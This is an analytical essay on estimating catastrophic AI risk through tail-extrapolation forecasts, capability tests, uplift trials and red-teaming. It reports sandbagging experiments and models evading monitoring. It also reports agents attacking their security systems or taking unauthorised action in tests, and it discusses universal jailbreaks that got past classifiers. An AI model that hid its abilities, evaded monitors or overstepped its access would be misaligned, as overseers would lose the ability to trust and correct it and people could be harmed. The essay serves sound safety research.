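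The more worrying event is a storm that damages the barrier, followed by another before crews have repaired it. This is much rarer, and van den Brink and de Goederen report that the recurrence intervals are uncertain by more than a factor of two because they are sensitive to the Gumbel parameters fitted to past water levels. Even a perfect fit to those levels would not account for future sea level rise. Every 10 centimetres of rise doubles the frequency of double closures, so a rise of 15 to 40 centimetres by 2050 would make them 3 to 14 times as likely.

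The 1987 stock market crash provides another test. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by 20.5%. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) turned the crash into a teaching exercise. Students get the yearly extremes for 28 years, ending on the Friday before the crash, and must estimate the chance that the next year will set a new record and the level the market should reach once in 40 years. Novak and Beirlant (2006), in *The magnitude of a market crash can be predicted*, argue that extreme value theory can help answer such questions from the data available on the eve of the crash. But this is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand would have been, because an analyst who already knows the answer can unintentionally favour the threshold or method that comes closest to it.

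Traffic engineers face the problem most like that of AI developers, because they want to forecast crashes from events in which nobody was hurt. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes how cameras record a junction for a few hours or days and software measures how close vehicles came to colliding. One common measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Engineers fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the shortest times and extend it to zero seconds, which means a crash. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) likewise treats collisions as the most extreme conflicts between road users.

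The engineers can make the forecast without crash records, then use those records to check it. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies in which this approach predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models did. The approach should work best when crashes are near misses that went slightly further. A driver who falls asleep may hit another car without any near misses that day, so the forecast could miss such crashes.

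### Forecasting the worst reply

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for something like time-to-collision in language models. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic. An ordinary safety test records whether a reply was harmful, so a query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 usually looks perfectly safe. They instead measured each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. They then converted p into a score:

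score = −log(−log p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. A probability of one in a million gives −2.6, 1% gives −1.5 and 50% gives 0.4. Unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 1, the score has no upper limit, so a straight line is possible.

Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail, which means that the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They justify the assumption partly by analogy with how models improve with longer training, so the main evidence for it is that the forecasts work.

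In an invented example, a tester measures 1,000 queries. One in 100 scores above −2.6, and one in 1,000 scores above −2.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by 0.4.

| Number of queries | Score that one query in that many exceeds | Chance that a query with this score gets a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.2 | 1 in 8,300 |
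| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.8 | 1 in 420 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1 in 58 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to get a bad reply about once in 58 tries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, and had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries about each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the query set sizes and models they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

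The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries above a chosen risk level and the chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

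| Forecast | Average error of the straight-line method | Average error of the log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a risk level | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The direction of the error matters for safety. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Fitting the extremes separately helps because a curve that describes typical queries well can be badly wrong about the worst ones.

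For most of these tests, a "bad reply" meant one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because the probability of a fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate. But a reply can convey the same fact in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and searched them for the fact itself. The average forecast error was about 1.5-fold, compared with threefold for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When no test query had reached a 50% chance of a bad reply but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

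Jones and colleagues also tried 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a Claude model different roles, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. This is a good result, though they warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

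Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply instead of one fixed sentence, which removes one weakness. Their forecasts of worst-case risk were reliable, but they went only from about 2,300 queries to about 5,400, which is hardly an extrapolation. They also split reworded versions of the same questions at random, so versions of one question could be in both the set used to make the forecast and the set used to test it.

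Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, which "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. But a billion queries will include kinds of query 10,000 times rarer than any that 100,000 queries would be likely to contain, and a line fitted to the smaller sample can't account for kinds that were absent from it.

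### When the worst queries are of a different kind

The main independent test so far suggests that extrapolating from the worst cases seen can underestimate the risk of worse ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. The bad behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The paper tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than small ones.

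This was a hard test because the ten highest of 44 scores make up nearly a quarter of the sample, so the line describes fairly ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones. Still, developers care most about prompts that people really send, whereas Jones and colleagues had used queries that a model wrote from a single template.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error into three main parts. The first is chance variation in the few highest test scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates only 34% of the time. The second is that the true tail may curve away from the line in either direction. The third arises when the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of input. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that gets past the model's refusals. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while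 a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the forecast will be far too low even though the line fits the test scores perfectly.

The error can also go the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too high on several other measures, including the length of the model's reply, apparently because those measures have an upper limit and the line continues past it.

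### Training a model to have a predictable tail

No forecaster can fix the third kind of error if the common inputs contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use results on the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Without a further constraint, this process can reduce the error by making the model riskier. In one run, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of a failure rose from 11% to over 50%. So their main method uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

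In Schwarzer and Niekum's main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. They used 44 prompts to forecast the highest leak probability among 891 others, which included a few optimized attacks that the 44 usually lacked. Before training, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of nearly 60. After training with their method, it was wrong by a factor of less than two, and the highest leak probability had fallen by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training the model only to leak less reduced the risk by about as much but improved the forecast far less. They also had an agent navigate a grid containing traps, and there ordinary training improved the forecast about as much as their method did, until they added a statistical correction to both.

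In the first runs on toxic prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models had stopped answering normally, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these results as evidence for the method. A gentler version, which kept the model close to its original behaviour, improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

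If a trading desk changed its behaviour so that its losses matched the model's forecasts, the back-test would look better, and the desk might either be safer or have moved its risk to something the test doesn't measure. Schwarzer and Niekum raise the same concern about AI models, which could learn to leak the password later in a reply, after the part that is scored. They checked 8,064 longer replies from the trained models and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original models. But they have trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their training also needs a large set of scored inputs that resemble the deployment, which developers lack for the gravest harms.

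### What the extrapolation requires

A forecast beyond the data, like subset simulation, needs a measurable scale that runs from harmless events to the harm itself. For a faulty power network, the number of homes without electricity is such a scale. For an AI agent, a developer could build a simulated control room and measure the probability that the agent issues a forbidden command, or the number of simulated homes it cuts off. For a novice planning a biological attack, the elicitation probability measures how readily the model reveals a dangerous fact, but it doesn't cover what happens after the reply. There is no agreed measure of how close a failed attempt came to killing thousands of people. A novice who obtained nine of ten necessary facts might have been one step from success or might have lacked the laboratory skill to use any of them.

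The observations must also be reasonably independent. Mild dependence matters little, and Embrechts and colleagues note that the same family of distributions still describes the maxima of many series whose values depend on one another. But a developer that counted copies of one agent, or one person's repeated tries, as separate observations would be far too confident in its extrapolation.

Even with plenty of independent data, extrapolation works only if the process that produced the observed cases works the same way in more extreme ones. Sea-level rise broke this condition for the Dutch barrier. Knowledge of the physics helps. Engelke and colleagues point out that AI weather models, which learn from past data, perform worse on record-breaking weather than physics-based models do. A power grid may behave smoothly while operators can still redirect electricity, then fail all at once when one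 overloaded line trips the next. A record of small faults might therefore be weak evidence about a regional blackout, however large the sample. A similar change occurs with a contagious pathogen, because after the first infections the number of deaths depends on how it spreads and no longer on the information the attacker got from the model. For an agent with a hidden plan, the change could come when it first has real access to the grid.

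An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem for the forecast than any of these. The calculation treats each query as a random draw, so a one-in-a-billion query should appear about once in a billion queries. But an attacker who searches for weaknesses might find that query within hours, or read about it online, and then repeat it until it works. Jones and colleagues tested misuse only by attackers who don't adapt, which they name as a limitation.

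A small change in the queries people send can make a forecast of the worst cases wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. For example, if two queries in a million use a new attack, the averages barely change, but the worst query in a million is probably one of the new ones. When they forecast password leaks from only the mildest type of prompt, the typical error grew from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of about 5,000, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

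Tail extrapolation can therefore roughly estimate how often ordinary use will lead to a particular bad output, such as a dangerous fact in a reply or a forbidden command in a simulated control room. The developer needs a representative sample of that use, should extrapolate by no more than about a factor of 1,000, and should allow for an error of at least a factor of ten in either direction. Such estimates are useful for an agent that oversteps during routine work, because no attacker is choosing its tasks and engineers can compare the forecast with the agent's later behaviour in simulation. They can't provide an upper limit on the chance of a regional blackout unless the simulation also reproduces how the real grid fails. For the biological attack, even an accurate forecast covers only the model's replies to people who don't adapt their approach, so it leaves out the people most likely to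 succeed.

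## Capability tests and the argument that a model cannot do it

The inability argument is that a model cannot cause a harm because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. If the model does lack that ability, it hardly matters how many attackers try or how cleverly they adapt their requests. The leading AI companies relied on this argument for their early releases, partly because a developer can test for an ability without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

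### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires some ability, C.
2. If the model had C, test T would reveal it.
3. The developer did all it could to bring out the model's best performance on T, and the model still fell short by a clear margin.
4. Nothing that happens after release will close that margin.

In the case of a novice planning a biological attack, C might be the ability to coach a beginner through laboratory work that usually takes years to learn, and T might be a set of questions about why such experiments fail. In the case of an agent that shuts down a power grid, C might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and T might be a test on a simulated copy of such a network. An agent that already has a login to the grid's controls doesn't need that ability, so the first premise can be true for one customer and false for another.

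The argument replaces an outcome that must never be allowed to occur with a test result that a developer can observe as often as it likes. But only the third premise is about the test result. The other premises connect that result to the harm, and a developer has to defend them the way a bank defends a model's conceptual soundness.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out a stricter version. A red team, meaning people who act as adversaries, first lists the ways users or the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out anything on the list. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, and must keep failing as it learns or as people modify it. The red team must also be about as good as real users, and the AI itself, at thinking of strategies.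 The conclusion should hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction, so the argument doesn't depend on safeguards.

Goemans and colleagues applied the idea to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their template starts with specific ways an attack could happen, derives proxy tasks from each, and links every test result to the claim it supports. A reviewer can then see more easily which attacks have no test.

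Doubts about the four premises add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each, it can be 81% sure that all four are true if they are independent, and could be as little as 80% sure if they are not. This figure can serve as θ, the prior probability that the harm is impossible, and it supports a stronger prediction than any realistic failure-free record could. But there is still about a one-in-five chance that the argument is unsound, and the test results can't show how large the risk would be then.

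### How companies define the dangerous ability

Companies use capability thresholds to define C. The main ones are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Company | Threshold | Ability that defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it |
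| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Taking the place of a scarce world-class specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High | Amplifying existing routes to severe harm |
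| OpenAI | Critical | Opening up unprecedented routes to severe harm |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, since a model that dangerous could do damage before release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is similarly structured around what the company calls critical capability levels. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but criticized the company for still relying on its own judgement.

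None of these definitions specifies a test, and "significantly" is as hard to enforce as "meaningful uplift". Anthropic admits that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Choosing the test in advance would have the same advantage as fixing a risk limit in advance, but models improve so fast that a test chosen a year ahead may be too easy by the time anyone uses it.

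### Testing novices with and without a model

The best evidence on whether a model would help a novice comes from uplift trials, which compare people who can use the model with people who can't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a design in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, and the difference in success rates measures how much the model helped.

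OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial that used written tasks. The trial randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the average score was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

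Later models helped far more with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Laboratory results have been different so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks modelled on work with viruses, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others.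 Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close.

The laboratory result supports only limited conclusions because just four people completed the sequence in one group and five in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly tripled the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. When they pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

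Still, the contrast with the written tests matters for the second premise. If most novices fail for lack of hands-on skill, a model can have the dangerous knowledge that a written test measures and still be unable to get a beginner through the work. A high written score is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, because a model that can't explain a procedure is unlikely to help anyone perform it.

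The trial also complicates the first premise, because five people completed the sequence without any model. Some novices don't need help from AI, so the relevant risk is the marginal risk the model adds.

### Whether the model did its best

A model's score on a test depends partly on how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability. This effort, called elicitation, includes better instructions, better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found provisions for elicitation in seven.

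The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?*, in the newsletter Point Estimate, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in at least one of ten attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 60% chance of failing all ten. Its developer might well report that it couldn't do the task, even though a real attacker could keep trying.

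Sandbagging is a harder problem, because more attempts won't help if the model is failing on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that a high score would lead to their arithmetic ability being removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when a high score had no such consequence. The test was artificial, but nobody had told the model to do badly.

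Testers can counter a model that hides its abilities by training it on the task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the AI Security Institute had one team prepare five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team try to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden performance. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score was not reliable evidence that a model had been hiding its abilities.

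That last drawback hardly matters for the inability argument, because a developer wants to know the highest score anyone could get out of the model. If a little training raises the score, an attacker with a copy of the model could do the same training. The method's main limit is that somebody has to supply a correct demonstration, which testers can do for arithmetic but not for developing a weapon that doesn't exist.

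Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it does in real use, but its ability to tell the difference removes one of the main reasons to expect that it will.

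OpenAI's most recent results make the third premise harder to defend for strong models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. These tests were adversarial, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the previous model did. The results give no evidence that Astra hid any ability on its own initiative. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning were one of the better ways to catch sandbagging, and OpenAI now wants methods that examine more than that reasoning. The company had already listed sandbagging as a research area in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

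Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the problem as central to its argument about misaligned models. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among other limitations, the report notes that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Whether the margin lasts

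People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as giving a model tools or letting it check its own work. Most improved results on the relevant tests by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Using them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model that tests well below a dangerous level of capability at release may therefore reach that level within months, even if the developer doesn't change it.

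Further training can add even more capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence of this in a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code.

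Kaplan compared pairs of OpenAI models using Anthropic's own overall capability score, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan adds that a company could avoid the limit with almost no downside by making a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

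The objection raised in that dispute over when to slow AI development also applies to the inability argument. A developer that tests a model before the end of training, or uses a measure that only correlates with C, may find a large margin that the finished model doesn't have. If only the developer can train the model, the developer can fix this by repeating the tests after every significant change. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can't recall the model or stop others from retraining it, so the margin has to be wide enough for every improvement that anyone will make.

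### The argument runs out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. It said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, though it had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 could do so.

One of its reasons was a small uplift trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of five or more would add significant risk. The measured ratio was below 2.8, but both averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Scores at the ends of those ranges would give ratios from 1.3 to more than six. The third premise failed because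 the model had not fallen short by a clear margin.

I think Anthropic was right to require proof that the model lacked the capability, because a trial that small might never have proved that the model was dangerous.

Other companies soon reached the same point. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2026 OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity.

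The next change came much faster. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a hardened web browser and operating system, and it turned unknown flaws into working attacks on both.

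One clear success is enough to refute a claim that a model cannot do something. Astra's attacks settled the question, whereas no number of failures could have proved inability. In this respect, the argument is easier to correct than most evidence for safety, and a developer can discover its mistake in a laboratory instead of after an attack.

Because Astra had the ability, OpenAI had to argue that the model wouldn't use it and that users couldn't misuse it. OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions, trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitoring that can stop a task. It also reported tests of whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was very hard or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of these tests, and Astra tried in none. This is encouraging, but the result reflects how Astra behaved in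 tests rather than what it can do, so whether it can recognise a test matters far more than it would for a capability test.

OpenAI acknowledged the change in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it called for an approach that goes beyond its existing framework. It had paused some training for two weeks. In September, it called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

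Anthropic had already changed what its thresholds trigger. Its first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. At each threshold, it now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects that this argument may still rely heavily on what the model can't do in one case, when sabotage by a misaligned model first becomes plausible.

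The threshold for automated AI research is the hardest to test because it concerns the ability to do a research team's whole job. In its *Updated Review* of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the company's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes scores from the August report. On a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and an unreleased model 62.8%. Nobody can tell from these scores alone how close a model is to replacing the researchers.

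In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the assessment found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That alone doesn't show that the company had crossed its threshold, because Anthropic measures the doubling against the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions, and the threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

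Two weeks later, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish article citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Meanwhile, METR warned in the title of a post (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure". On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. A developer would not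 need to say this if it could still soundly argue that its models were unable to help with either.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on a model's inability to cause harm, and that later ones couldn't because improving models would eventually cross the capability thresholds. This argument still works very well for weak models. A small model that can't write a working program won't break into a power company, and its developer can show this in an afternoon.

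For the strongest models, the two harms differ. Astra can break into hardened systems, so a claim that an agent couldn't shut down a power grid now depends on the agent's access, the grid's defences and the people watching it. For the biological attack, the laboratory trial gives some reason to think that a lack of practical skill still holds novices back, but it tested models from mid-2025 and had too few successes to rule out a large effect. Once a model has the ability, further capability tests can't show how often people will misuse it or whether the next serious attempt would get past its safeguards.

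## What a failed search for failures shows

When a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to rely on safeguards, and the usual way to test safeguards is to attack them. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures. This gives AI developers a supply of failures to study, as ordinary trading does for banks. If a tester gets a model to explain a dangerous procedure and reports it to the developer, the safeguard has failed but nobody has been harmed. Testers do have to contain the exercise. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

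A single failure refutes the claim that the safeguards prevent such failures. If the red team finds nothing, that supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have found a flaw if one existed.

### How much a clean search should change your mind

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and a red team then finds none. Let q be the assessor's starting probability and d the detection rate, the chance that the search would find such a flaw if it existed. The probability that the flaw exists anyway is

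q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

With a detection rate of 80%, the assessor's 50% falls to 17%. With a detection rate of 20%, it falls only to 44%.

| Starting probability of a flaw | After a clean search with 20% detection | 50% detection | 80% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% |

The bottom row is the realistic one for an important kind of flaw, the universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly all the forbidden requests in some field. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. OpenAI accepts that some probably exist for any model, and aims to make them hard to find.

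A model that shows no failures in one search can also fail in another. OpenAI found no failures when it tested GPT-6 Astra on very hard tasks, but warned that this did not establish how the model would behave elsewhere. Within a month, UK AISI reported that Astra had made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in AISI's own simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

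### Anthropic's two trials

In early 2025 Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large search for universal jailbreaks. The search tested constitutional classifiers, programs that screen what users ask a model and what the model answers. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of those invited actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

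The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have released it. One report seemed to succeed at first because a programming error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues blame the surrounding software, not the classifiers. That is fair to the classifiers, but an attacker can benefit from a failure in either part.

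The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also have shown worrying gaps. In nine reports, jailbreaks got at least half the detail on more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But a novice could fill some gaps from other sources, and an obstacle that blocks one step may not block the next.

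Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

This doesn't prove that the invited testers missed a flaw, because the questions were different and the public had some advantages. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally try to fix a weakness it noticed.

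All four successes came in the last two days, though, so a trial that ended after five days would have produced another clean result. If the successes had been equally likely to come at any point in the week, the chance of this timing would have been only 0.7%. Participants were presumably learning as they went, and Anthropic had added cash prizes on the third day.

### Estimating the detection rate

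Neither trial measured how often its testers would find an existing flaw. A developer can estimate this rate by secretly planting flaws. If it plants ten and the red team finds six, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 88%. The estimate applies to natural flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Auditors use a similar approach when they train a model to have a hidden objective and ask a team to discover it.

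Testers can also run the same search on systems with weaker safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). They combined widely known methods into 1,000 random attacks, added 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together, and tried them all on four leading models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
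|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The search found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, so the zeros probably reflect better safeguards, but they don't show that no jailbreak exists. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%, by the rule of three. Since the methods can be combined in more than 100 million ways, about 300,000 attacks could still work at that rate. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often more powerful.

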